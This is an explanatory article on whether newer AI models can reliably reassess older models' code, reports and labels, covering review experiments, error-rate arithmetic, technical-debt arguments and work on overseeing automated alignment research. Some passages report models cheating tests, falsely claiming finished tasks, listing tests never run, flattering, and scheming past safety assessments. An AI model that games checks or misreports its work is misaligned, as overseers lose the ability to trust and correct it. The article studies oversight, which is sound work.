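# Can Newer AI Models Reliably Review the Work of Older Ones?

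## What reviewing older AI work involves

AI models write code, proofs, data analyses, labels and summaries, and people keep using that work after a more capable model has replaced the one that produced it. A reassessment is a later review to decide whether to keep, repair or discard a piece of that work. A newer model is a natural choice of reviewer because experts are slow and expensive and there is a lot to read. Few experiments have directly tested whether a newer model's judgments of older work are reliable. Most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as two current models reviewing each other's work or one model retrying its own.

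A hypothetical company adopted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, at the end of September 2025. A year later, it has thousands of code changes and hundreds of internal reports that the model wrote. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire the model two months later, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. The company switches and asks Sonnet 5.5 which of the old files it can still trust. In this example, Sonnet 4.5 is the author model and Sonnet 5.5 is the reviewing model. They belong to different generations if the newer release is measurably more capable than the earlier ones. After the retirement date, the company can no longer run the author model through Anthropic's interface to see how it reached a result, so it has only the outputs and any records it kept.

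The need to review older models' work will come up often. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant Copilot would drop six models, including Sonnet 4.5, on September 1, 2026. On November 23, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 as well.

### Which work has an outside test

The company's question is much easier to answer when a piece of work can be shown to be right or wrong without relying on another model's opinion. How far this is possible varies a good deal between kinds of work.

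| Kind of work | Outside test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Running it against its tests | Faults that no test exercises |
| Proofs in a formal language | A proof checker, a program that verifies each step | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Proofs in ordinary prose | None, short of formalising them | Everything an expert reader might miss |
| Data analyses | Rerunning them on the original data | Whether the statistical model suits the data |
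| Labels and judgements | Later events, where there are any | Most cases |
| Literature summaries | Looking up the cited works | Omissions and slant |
| Earlier reviews | Bugs and fixes that turned up afterwards | Faults that nobody has hit yet |

Code is harder to review reliably than it looks, because faulty programs can pass the available tests. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) examined 488 failing programs from three code models. Only 9.0% had a failing public test that helped locate the fault, and the largest group of failures passed every test the user could see. Passing tests may therefore be only weak evidence that a company's old files are correct.

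In data analysis, passing tests can make models worse at repairing bugs. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) examines statistical programs that run without errors but rest on a wrong model of the data. Of the bugs that ordinary tests do not reveal, models repaired 36% without feedback and 27% when they saw unit-test results, apparently because a passing test leads them to treat the program as correct. With feedback on calibration (roughly, whether the stated probabilities match what happens), they repaired 46%. The company should therefore be cautious about attaching old test results to the files it sends for review.

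Labels and prose summaries often have no test to check them against. The newer model can then only compare its own judgement with the older model's, and both may miss the same errors.

### Finding, repairing, redoing

"Review" covers three tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Finding an error means deciding that a piece of work is wrong, and usually where. Repairing means correcting the work without breaking the parts that were already right. Redoing means starting again from the original request.

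In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used five reasoning tasks to test separately how well models find mistakes and how well they correct them. The models of the time were bad at locating mistakes in a chain of reasoning, but they corrected them well once the researchers told them where the mistakes were.

*SoK* (2026), which covers bugs in operating system kernels, reports the opposite: when thirteen patch-writing configurations were run on 80 difficult crashes, locating the fault proved far easier than repairing it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each kernel case began with a crash, so nobody had to discover that something was wrong. Also, under the loosest measure, a patch had the right location if it changed any file that the developers' own fix had changed. The company's archive has no crash reports,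 so the older finding about reasoning errors is probably the closer guide, though the models in it are several generations old.

A reviewer that corrects drafts can also break ones that were right, so an evaluation should count both outcomes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 review each other's answers to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. Opus fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's drafts and broke 5, raising their pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Opus's drafts and broke 13, lowering their pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%. The two models are contemporaries from rival developers, so the experiment doesn't directly test review across generations, but Opus was clearly the stronger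 author on these problems.

The same data can be used to compare reviewing old work with redoing it. Opus passed 106 of the 116 problems working alone and 104 working from GPT-5.5's drafts, so the drafts gave it no measurable help. Reviewing also cost slightly more than writing a fresh solution, at about $0.25 per problem against $0.23, even excluding the price of the draft. On that evidence, the company might as well have everything rewritten. However, contest problems come with a complete statement of what the program must do. Much of the work in a company archive has no such statement, and other code may now depend on how the old version behaves.

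Other studies differ on whether a model should see a failed draft, though most of them let models retry their own work and so are less like the company's case. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) finds that small code models do better if they never see the failure. When shown the old program, they edit it only lightly. The share of retries nearly identical to the previous attempt rose from 2–14% to 33–68%. This anchoring did less harm as the models grew, since a larger model's failed draft is a better place to start. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) describes a similar effect when a second pass starts from a weak draft, where the reviewer keeps the draft's brittle details instead of using a sturdier design.

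By contrast, *Solvita* (2026) reports that patching beat full rewriting on every benchmark it tried when both were limited to eight rounds, because rewrites kept breaking parts of the previous draft that were correct. *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025) found that redrafting corrected more wrong programs than step-by-step refinement did, but also broke more correct ones. The paper attributes the damage to the models' weak ability to tell correct code from incorrect code. If that is right, the choice between repairing and redoing matters less than it first appears, because a company that knew which files were wrong could redo only those.

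### A stronger author and a weaker checker

Much of the research on checking AI output concerns the reverse problem, in which the checker is weaker than the author. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they look for ways people can use tools to judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) motivates this research by noting that models will keep improving while human intelligence will not.

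A newer model reviewing older work can often solve the problem itself and compare answers, which a weaker checker cannot do. As a small example of what can happen when the checker is weaker, GPT-5.5 broke more of Opus's drafts than it fixed. But the newer model is at a disadvantage when it lacks the instructions, data and context that the author had, which may happen because it comes to the work later. A method that helps a weak checker may also help a strong one, but the success rates measured with the weak checker do not apply to the strong one.

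### Catch rate, false alarm rate, residual error rate

Three quantities describe a reviewer that accepts or rejects each piece of work:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly rejects.
- The residual error rate is the share of wrong outputs among those it has accepted.

Papers often use other names for the catch rate and the false alarm rate. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the true negative rate as the probability that a verifier rejects an incorrect response, which is the same as the catch rate. It defines the true positive rate as the probability that a verifier accepts a correct response, so the false alarm rate is one minus the true positive rate.

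Suppose the company's archive holds 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewing model has a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It flags 700 of the wrong outputs and 900 of the 9,000 correct ones, so 44% of its 1,600 flags point to a real error. It accepts the other 8,400 outputs, of which 300 are wrong. That is a residual error rate of 3.6%, down from 10% in the full archive, but somebody must now look at the 1,600 flagged outputs.

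In general, with starting error rate *e*, catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*,

residual error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

A catch rate alone doesn't show whether review lowers the error rate. A reviewer that rejected 70% of everything at random would also have a catch rate of 70%, and 10% of what it accepted would still be wrong. The residual error rate falls below the starting rate only when *c* exceeds *f*. In the example, it depends mostly on the catch rate. Halving the false alarm rate cuts the flags from 1,600 to 1,150 but lowers the residual error rate only from 3.6% to 3.4%. Raising the catch rate to 90% instead lowers it to 1.2%.

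The starting error rate matters as much as either. Here is the same reviewer on three archives of 10,000 outputs:

| Wrong at the start | Flagged | Flags that are real errors | Accepted | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 1,120 | 12.5% | 8,880 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 1,600 | 44% | 8,400 | 3.6% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,800 | 75% | 7,200 | 12.5% |

How reliable this reviewer is depends on the archive it reviews. In the cleanest archive, seven in eight of its flags are false, and in the worst, one in eight of the outputs it accepts is wrong. Published test results can mislead for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues gave their verifiers equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses where they could, which is a sensible way to measure the two rates. But on such a set, 87.5% of our reviewer's flags would be real, twice the share the company would see.

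The company does not know its starting error rate and cannot read it directly from the reviewer's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why, using a judge with the same two error rates as the reviewer above. In the main example, the reviewer accepts 84% of the archive although 90% is correct. If people label a sample by hand, the company can estimate how often the reviewer accepts correct outputs (90%) and wrong ones (30%), and use those rates to correct the bias. The estimated share of correct outputs is then (84% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 90%. This works only if the sample resembles the archive. A catch rate measured on short scripts may not hold for long reports.

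How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the time they take and the damage they do. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer at OpenAI. Under their condition, the chance that a finding is correct times what it saves must exceed the effort of having a person check it plus the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. If checking a flag takes an hour and false alarms do no other harm, a real find must save at least 2.3 hours in the 10% archive and eight hours in the 2% archive to justify the checking.

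### From CriticGPT to current reviewers

CriticGPT, which OpenAI announced in June 2024, is the best-known early model trained to criticise another model's output. It was a version of GPT-4 that pointed out errors in ChatGPT's code. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that people reviewing with its help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had marked as flawless, which is close to reassessing old labels. When CriticGPT raised a problem, people who checked the answer again confirmed a serious one in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second rater worked without a critique. However, CriticGPT and the ChatGPT version in the study started from the same checkpoint, so the study did not test a newer generation reviewing an older one. CriticGPT also invented bugs more often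 than people did.

Later work has divided reviewing in much the same way as the three tasks. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic first to detect errors and then to give advice that helps another model fix them. Trębacz and colleagues judged CriticGPT unsuitable for practical deployment. They built a successor that can read the whole code repository and run the code, and they accepted missing some errors to reduce false alarms. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, although the team warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

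GitHub now sends the same change to several reviewers at once and combines their findings. Its test set consists of 219 proposed changes, with an answer key that GitHub assembled from human reviews, later fixes, analysis tools and AI models, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that, at $3 a review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup. In a separate trial on live code changes, 75% of the comments from GitHub's middle tier pointed to real issues. These figures are for bugs and comments, but the company in the example needs to count whole files, so it can't get a residual error rate from them. They also come from changes reviewed before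 they are merged, when the author is usually still available to answer questions.

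## The arguments for and against relying on later models

The company in the example can pay to check and clean up each old file now, or leave the work to a model better than Sonnet 5.5. Some programmers recommend waiting. Researchers who study how to check AI-written research are more cautious, because they doubt that every error becomes visible in time.

### Leaving the cleanup to the next model

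Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts and weak design that make software harder to change later. In *Stop worrying about technical debt* (July 2026), Charlie Graham argued that this debt now lasts only until the next model comes out, which is often a few months. It used to last longer because cleaning up was tedious and risky, and programmers always put the next feature first. Whenever a new frontier model appears, Graham has it go through his company's code to find and fix security, performance and style problems that older models overlooked. He gives no figures for how many faults each new model finds, misses or introduces, so we can't tell from his post how well the practice works.

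Others have put the same view in economic terms. Conffab's *This is a Time of Technical Deflation* (2026) quotes Dan Shapiro's point that a company with technical debt owes work, and the cost of work is falling. In *Negative-interest tech debt*, Duffield (2026) treats each fault as having an interest rate. The rate is high for a bad modelling decision, because new code keeps coming to depend on it and makes it harder to reverse, and low for a badly structured class that nothing depends on. If models improve fast enough, even the bad modelling decision may be easier to fix in six months than today, which would make its interest rate negative. Duffield calls putting off a fix for this reason a gamble, since nobody knows how much better the models will get.

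For the gamble to pay off, repair must get cheaper faster than dependent work and damage pile up. Suppose a fault costs *C* to repair today. Each new generation of models cuts the price of a given repair by a fraction *d*, while the amount of work that has to change along with it grows by a fraction *g*. Until someone repairs the fault, it does damage *D* per generation. Waiting *n* generations then costs

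*C*[(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*)]ⁿ + *nD*,

and waiting makes sense only if this is less than *C*. Duffield's interest rate is (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) − 1 per generation.

In this invented example, a faulty module costs $1,000 to repair today, and a new model arrives every six months and halves the price of any given repair.

| Company repairs the module | Dependent code grows 50% per release, no damage | Dependent code grows 150% per release, no damage | 50% growth, $150 damage per release | 50% growth, $300 damage per release |
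|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| After one release | $750 | $1,250 | $900 | $1,050 |
| After two releases | $563 | $1,563 | $863 | $1,163 |
| After three releases | $422 | $1,953 | $872 | $1,322 |

The interest rate is −25% per release with 50% growth and +25% with 150% growth, although the models improve at the same speed in both cases. Damage can make waiting a mistake even when the interest rate is negative. If the damage is $150 per release, the company should wait for two releases and then repair the module. If it is $300, the company should repair the module now.

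Critics of the repair-later view dispute each of these quantities. One Happy Fellow, in *The Subprime Technical Debt Crisis*, argues that new models raise *g* as well as *d*, because programmers use them to add code faster, and that the gains from new models will eventually level out, leaving code too complex for the latest model to understand. In the illustration, if improvement stopped after the second release, the $563 repair would cost $844 six months later. jmduke (2026), in *Tech debt is weird*, a reply to Duffield, argues that debt does damage even in code nobody ever wanted to change, as when an outage lasts twice as long as it should because nobody understands the system. jmduke also finds that models add debt by default unless someone supervises them closely, and that the computing they use for repairs costs money.

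Graham expects that in six months to a year AI will probably be able to rebuild much of today's code from scratch with a cleaner design. In *My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison says such rewrites rarely work in his experience. The old system keeps changing while the new one is being built, and the team discovers that nobody fully knows what the old system does. He would add as many automated tests as possible to the old system and then improve it piece by piece. His experience is with human teams, and AI can write the new code faster, but it would still have to work out what the old system does.

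Graham concedes that early decisions about architecture still deserve care. He also thinks code needs enough structure for a model to understand what it is changing and show that it has not broken the product.

Graham's argument covers both shortcuts that a team took knowingly and errors that nobody has noticed, but the economic reasoning is much stronger for the known shortcuts. If the company has a list of 100 faulty modules, it can give the list to a later model, and only the price matters. If it has no list and the later model catches 70% of them, 30 modules stay faulty. At $150 each, they cost the company $4,500 every six months until someone finds them another way.

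### Is checking easier than producing?

People who expect later models to find the unknown errors often assume that checking work is easier than producing it. The best-known statement of this in AI safety comes from Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). His *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) calls it a very general principle that holds across many domains, including alignment research. He limited it to "a lot of tasks that we care about" in an interview with 80,000 Hours the following year. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve.

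Software is harder to check than a sudoku, where a finished grid either follows a few fixed rules or doesn't. One bad result shows that a program is wrong, but showing that it is right means considering every input it might receive. A developer building a login page can pick a design that is easy to defend, but the checker has to rule out every attack on whatever design the developer picked. Leike himself left open whether code is easier to evaluate than to write when the evaluator cannot run it.

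A newer model can sometimes review an older model's work by redoing it, even when checking the work is no easier than doing it. But if the old model labelled a customer complaint "minor" and the new one labels it "serious", the company still needs a reason to prefer one label.

### Judging the output and judging the process

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating work. An evaluator can examine the output, for instance by reading a string theory textbook and trying to follow its claims, or examine the process that produced it, for instance by asking about the authors' reputation and the peer review. Most real evaluation mixes the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story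 that good. A superintelligent Bob could, so the same story from him would be weaker evidence.

The example is encouraging for a newer model reviewing an older one, since a stronger reviewer is more likely to detect when a weaker author's plausible story is false. But the reviewer also needs information about the author. Carlsmith describes a manager whose checks catch an employee's innocent bugs but would miss bugs the employee hid on purpose, so the checks are good enough only if the manager has reason to trust the employee. Similarly, a company should look for different errors if it knows that its old model's reports sometimes listed tests that were never run than if it knows nothing about the model's habits.

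How far anyone can judge the output itself varies with the subject. Carlsmith distinguishes three cases:

- In what he calls "number-go-up" work, the evaluator asks whether a precise measurement improved. If the old model rewrote a program to make it faster, the company can time both versions.
- In "normal science", experiments and mathematics constrain the answer even though judging a result takes some skill. The old model's analysis of customer data belongs here, if the data still exist.
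- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, the evaluator can only think and argue. A report on whether to enter a new market is close to this when the company first reads it.

He is reasonably optimistic about the first two, because experiments and formal methods have let people in those fields agree on a great deal. He worries more about conceptual work, where people have a much weaker record of settling disputes.

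The categories depend on the evidence available at the time of evaluation, so a piece of work can move from one category to another. Carlsmith notes that some questions about deceptive AI were purely theoretical until there were models capable enough to experiment on. A market forecast that Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 2025 was conceptual work at the time, but by late 2026 the company may have the sales figures to check it. A later reviewer has this advantage over an earlier one even if the two are equally capable.

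Carlsmith is writing about whether people, with AI help, can evaluate AI research at the level of top human experts, not about newer models reviewing old files. His distinction between output and process still applies well here, as does his suggestion for trusting a model beyond the cases people can check. If we can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, we can train a model on level one, test it on level two, and treat the result as evidence about level three. The company could similarly test Sonnet 5.5 on easy old files with known answers and then on harder ones, though it would still be guessing about the files nobody can grade.

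Researchers can sometimes choose problems whose results can be checked. In an August 2026 study of automated alignment research, Anthropic assigned a scoring metric to each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in data. The metrics make results easier to compare, but somebody still has to judge whether each one measures the right thing.

### Errors that survive review

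In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute make the most detailed case that some errors will get through. They examine a plan in which AI agents of one generation research whether the next generation is safe to deploy. People and agents then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agents do not sabotage the research, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong because of mistakes that nobody notices.

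The mistakes arise in "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard for a good result and which people judge with systematic errors. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus has no precise criteria, but people do it well, so it is easy to supervise. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a larger one also has no precise criteria, and people may make consistent mistakes when they judge it.

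Developers train models partly on what human judges approve of. Training discourages the errors that judges notice but leaves the others in place, or even encourages them if the flawed version reads better. The remaining errors therefore tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues give several further reasons to expect trouble. They are all about people and agents assessing a model that is still to come, so some apply better than others when a newer model looks back:

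| Reason that errors get through | Does it apply to a newer model reviewing older work? |
|---|---|
| Training for approval leaves errors that people miss | Yes, the archive still contains them; whether the newer model also misses them depends on its training |
| Models make mistakes unlike human ones | Partly; a newer model may recognise them better than people do, or make them itself |
| Outputs share causes of error | Yes, especially if one model wrote the whole archive |
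| There is too much to read | Less so for the model, but people still have to check what it flags |
| People cannot follow the argument | Less so for the old work, but they may not be able to follow the reviewer's reasons either |
| Sound results add up to an unsound conclusion | Yes |
| An error does its harm before anyone corrects it | Only for some work |

A file-by-file review can completely miss problems in how results combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but if they all assume the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten fail.

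Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten papers has a 10% chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if a single shared assumption determines whether they are all right or all wrong. A reviewing model could correctly assign each paper a 90% chance of being right, and a reader who then treated the papers as independent would be far too confident that at least one was right.

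Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are hard to find, because a group of papers can be interdependent even when no two of them are. The authors point to existing methods for drawing up safety arguments that map such dependencies. The company could ask its reviewing model for a simpler version, which would list the assumptions that appear in many of the old reports. If one later proved false, the company would at least know which reports to withdraw.

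### Does a later reviewer escape the same pressure?

If the people who rated Sonnet 4.5's answers tended to approve of analyses that confidently inferred causation from correlation, the model would have learned to write such analyses. If similar people rated the newer model's answers, it would have learned to write them too, and probably to rate them highly when reviewing. Greater capability might not help, since a more capable model may just be better at producing and defending what the raters liked.

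Two models can share biases even if their raters have had no contact. Bowkis and colleagues mention agents trained against the same reward model, a program that predicts human ratings and supplies the score during training. Each agent inherits the reward model's biases. They also point out that human reviewers share biases. Switching to another developer's model therefore removes some shared causes of error but not all.

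A newer model is more likely to catch the error if part of its training came from a source the raters didn't control. For example, a program that crashes gets a bad score however well it reads, and a forecast can be compared with what happened. If the newer model was trained on many cases in which confident causal claims later failed, it may be less likely to accept such claims, even in reports nobody can test.

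People disagree about whether such learning carries over to work that is hard to supervise. Some expect that training models on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will improve them at everything else too. Bowkis and colleagues doubt it. They accept that models already write well, but they attribute this to people being able to judge writing reliably and so give useful feedback. More basically, they object that nobody can measure how well a skill has carried over to a task if nobody can evaluate the results. This seems to us a good reason not to assume that skills carry over, but it isn't evidence that they don't.

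A reviewing model could be tested in two ways where the answer is known. One uses tasks that only experts can judge. The other uses research completed after the model's training data ends. This second test suits a reviewer of older work, because questions that were open when the older model wrote have often been settled since. But a newer model's training data usually ends later too, so that data may already include the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it would make the reviewer look better than it is.

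The paper also proposes an exercise in which one team uses a model to hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. The company could run a small version by planting errors in copies of its old reports. A poor result would be a clear warning, but a good one would be less informative because planted errors may be easier to see than those that training left behind.

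Some serious errors are easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such behavior should be less common in ordinary archived work, since most of those tasks were possible. Where it does occur, a reviewer that can run the code has a good chance of finding it, whatever its raters thought. The test results are also useful evidence about the process in Carlsmith's sense, because they give the company reason not to accept an old model's claim that a task is complete.

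### When correction comes too late

Even a reviewer that finds every error is of limited use if it arrives after the errors have caused harm. Carlsmith points out that if a model's flattery or cheating spoils an experiment in making AI more capable, researchers lose some time and try again, but they may not get another try if it spoils the argument that a dangerous model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues note that science has usually corrected its mistakes through repeated attempts, as when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible aether. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned model before anyone corrected the mistake.

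Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is more hopeful about errors in early work. It considers handing almost all safety research to AI systems, and argues that the first systems can be imperfect if they are good enough to improve their successors. The author tentatively puts the chance of managing the risks above 90%, given a good start and a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers. This is a personal estimate not based on data, and the post mostly assumes that the first systems aren't scheming. It also acknowledges that people cannot effectively check the work of improving successors, so the plan has the same problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

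Mistakes in most of the company's old work are much easier to correct. If a later model finds a bug in an internal tool, someone can fix it. But fixing a security hole doesn't bring back the customer data that leaked through it, and correcting a report doesn't reverse a decision that managers have already carried out. Errors can also spread into other systems. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an agent invents a flawed metric, the flaw passes into all the research that optimises for that metric. Similarly, if the company used old labels to train a classifier, correcting the labels doesn't change the classifier until someone retrains it.

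When a decision can't be undone, a review beforehand can be worth more than a more accurate review afterward. If a report has a 10% chance of being wrong, and acting on a wrong report would cost $200,000, a reviewer that catches 50% of wrong reports prevents an average loss of $10,000 by reading it before the decision, leaving aside the cost of false alarms. Reading it a year later, even a reviewer that catches 95% can't prevent any of the loss, because the decision has already been made.

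The company also has one deadline unrelated to harm, because Anthropic will retire Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November 2026. Until then, the company can give the model tasks with known answers and record where it tends to fail. A later reviewer could use that record to decide where to look first.

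## Experiments that pair weaker authors with stronger reviewers

Two studies from 2025 measured how well language models check one another's answers across many author-reviewer pairs. Neither was designed to test successive releases, but both include stronger models reviewing weaker ones, so they show how much the difference in strength helps.

### Whose mistakes are easy to catch?

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, each as both author and reviewer. Fourteen were open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models worked on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions of college-level knowledge and 901 problems that required reasoning about text, all drawn from 12 benchmarks. Every problem had a known answer, which the researchers used for scoring but did not show to the reviewers.

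Each model wrote 64 answers to each problem. A reviewer then received the problem and one answer, wrote out its reasoning and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

The catch rate depended heavily on which model had written the answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. The researchers compared authors only on problems that every author had got wrong at least once, so harder problems alone don't explain the gap. The false alarm rate fell only slightly as authors got stronger.

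In the company's archive, where 10% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer with a 68% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate would reduce the residual error rate to 3.8%. With a 17% catch rate, it would fall only to 9.3%. The 68% figure is more relevant to a reassessment because the 17% figure comes from an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, reviewing a newer one, Qwen3-32B.

Weaker authors' errors are easier to catch because more of them are obvious. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. It found fewer of these problems in stronger authors' answers.

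One of their examples shows the difference. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The only even prime is 2, so the sum is even if both people pick 2 or neither does, which gives 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but its reasoning was otherwise consistent, and it arrived at 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer, even though it could evidently solve the problem.

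Sonnet 4.5 is a far stronger author than Llama-3.1-8B, and people who used its files over the past year have probably noticed any that were unfinished or self-contradictory. The errors still in the archive are therefore more likely to resemble GPT-4o's than Llama's. Sonnet 5.5 is also a far stronger reviewer than Qwen2.5-72B, and we can't tell from the study which of these differences matters more.

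### Correct answers that reviewers reject

Reviewers rejected more correct answers when the problems were harder. They often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a mistake in their own solution can make a correct answer look wrong.

In one case, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob returns a ball of the colour Alice moved. Two of the six balls in his bag have that colour, so the probability is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models in the study, got this right, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

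To see how common this was, the researchers sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1-mini look for mistakes in GPT-4o's reviews of them. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. That figure depends on GPT-4.1-mini's judgement, and by the same count most false rejections had some other explanation.

When there are only a few possible answers, a reviewer that solves the problem itself and compares answers can do worse than guessing. Suppose the company's complaints are labelled minor, moderate or serious, and the reviewing model always mislabels some difficult group of them. It will reject every correct label in that group. When the author is wrong too, both models have the same two wrong labels to choose from. If each picks between them at random, they will agree half the time, and the reviewer will catch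 only half the errors. A coin toss would also catch half the errors, but would reject only half of the correct labels. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why reviewers scored below chance on some hard text problems. If Sonnet 5.5 disagrees with an old label on a complaint that is hard to classify, the disagreement alone is weak evidence that the old label was wrong.

### How much a stronger reviewer helps

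Models that solved more problems were generally better reviewers, but how much better depended on the problem's difficulty. The study measures reviewing ability by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers accepted. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Share of all models' answers that were correct | Effect of a stronger reviewer in mathematics |
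|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Balanced accuracy levels off near 65% |
| 40–50% (medium) | It rises steadily with the reviewer's own ability |
| 80–90% (easy) | It rises steadily, then sharply among models that solve about 90% or more |

On hard problems, even the best reviewers often can't find the answer themselves. In one hard group, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous Qwen generation, solved about 40%, yet both judged answers with a balanced accuracy of around 70%. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generation.

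Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy as reviewers on those problems differed by about 10 points. The researchers suggest that skills other than problem-solving matter here, such as noticing a subtle error in a convincing argument.

The main patterns also held for a larger model, Qwen3-235B, for three review prompts, and for two models that reason at length before answering. But the reasoning models caught more errors as problems got easier, which the other models did not do consistently.

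A stronger reviewer can make up for much of an author's weakness when it has many answers to choose from. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. But GPT-4o was filtering 64 answers to each problem, while the company usually has one version of each file. If the reviewer rejects that version, someone has to produce another.

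### Verifier gain and model families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks that covered logic puzzles, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. They proposed a measure of how much a reviewer improves an author's results:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and solver accuracy is the share of all the author's answers that are correct. The gain is precision minus solver accuracy, which equals the starting error rate minus the residual error rate. In the main example from the company's archive, the gain is 10% − 3.6%, or 6.4 percentage points.

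Verifier gain can rank reviewers differently from ordinary accuracy. A reviewer that accepted the whole archive would give the right verdict on 90% of the files and have a gain of zero. The reviewer in the example gives the right verdict on only 88%, because it wrongly rejects 900 files, but the files it accepts contain a smaller share of errors than the whole archive.

The formula describes a system that asks the author for another answer each time the reviewer rejects one. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that verifier gain predicted the improvement well. For an archive, verifier gain is the drop in the error rate among the files the company keeps. It doesn't include the work of replacing or checking the rest.

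Gains were smallest when models reviewed their own answers and largest when they reviewed answers from another model family. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. The newer *Verification Mirage* (2026) similarly found that all six models it tested on questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

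Lu and colleagues define a family narrowly, so this result isn't necessarily a warning against asking one Claude model to review another. They count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, and likewise the versions of a model before and after its later training. They also treat the study's DeepSeek models as a separate family, although DeepSeek built them on Qwen. "Same family" therefore means different sizes of roughly the same release, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama reviewing a 70-billion-parameter one.

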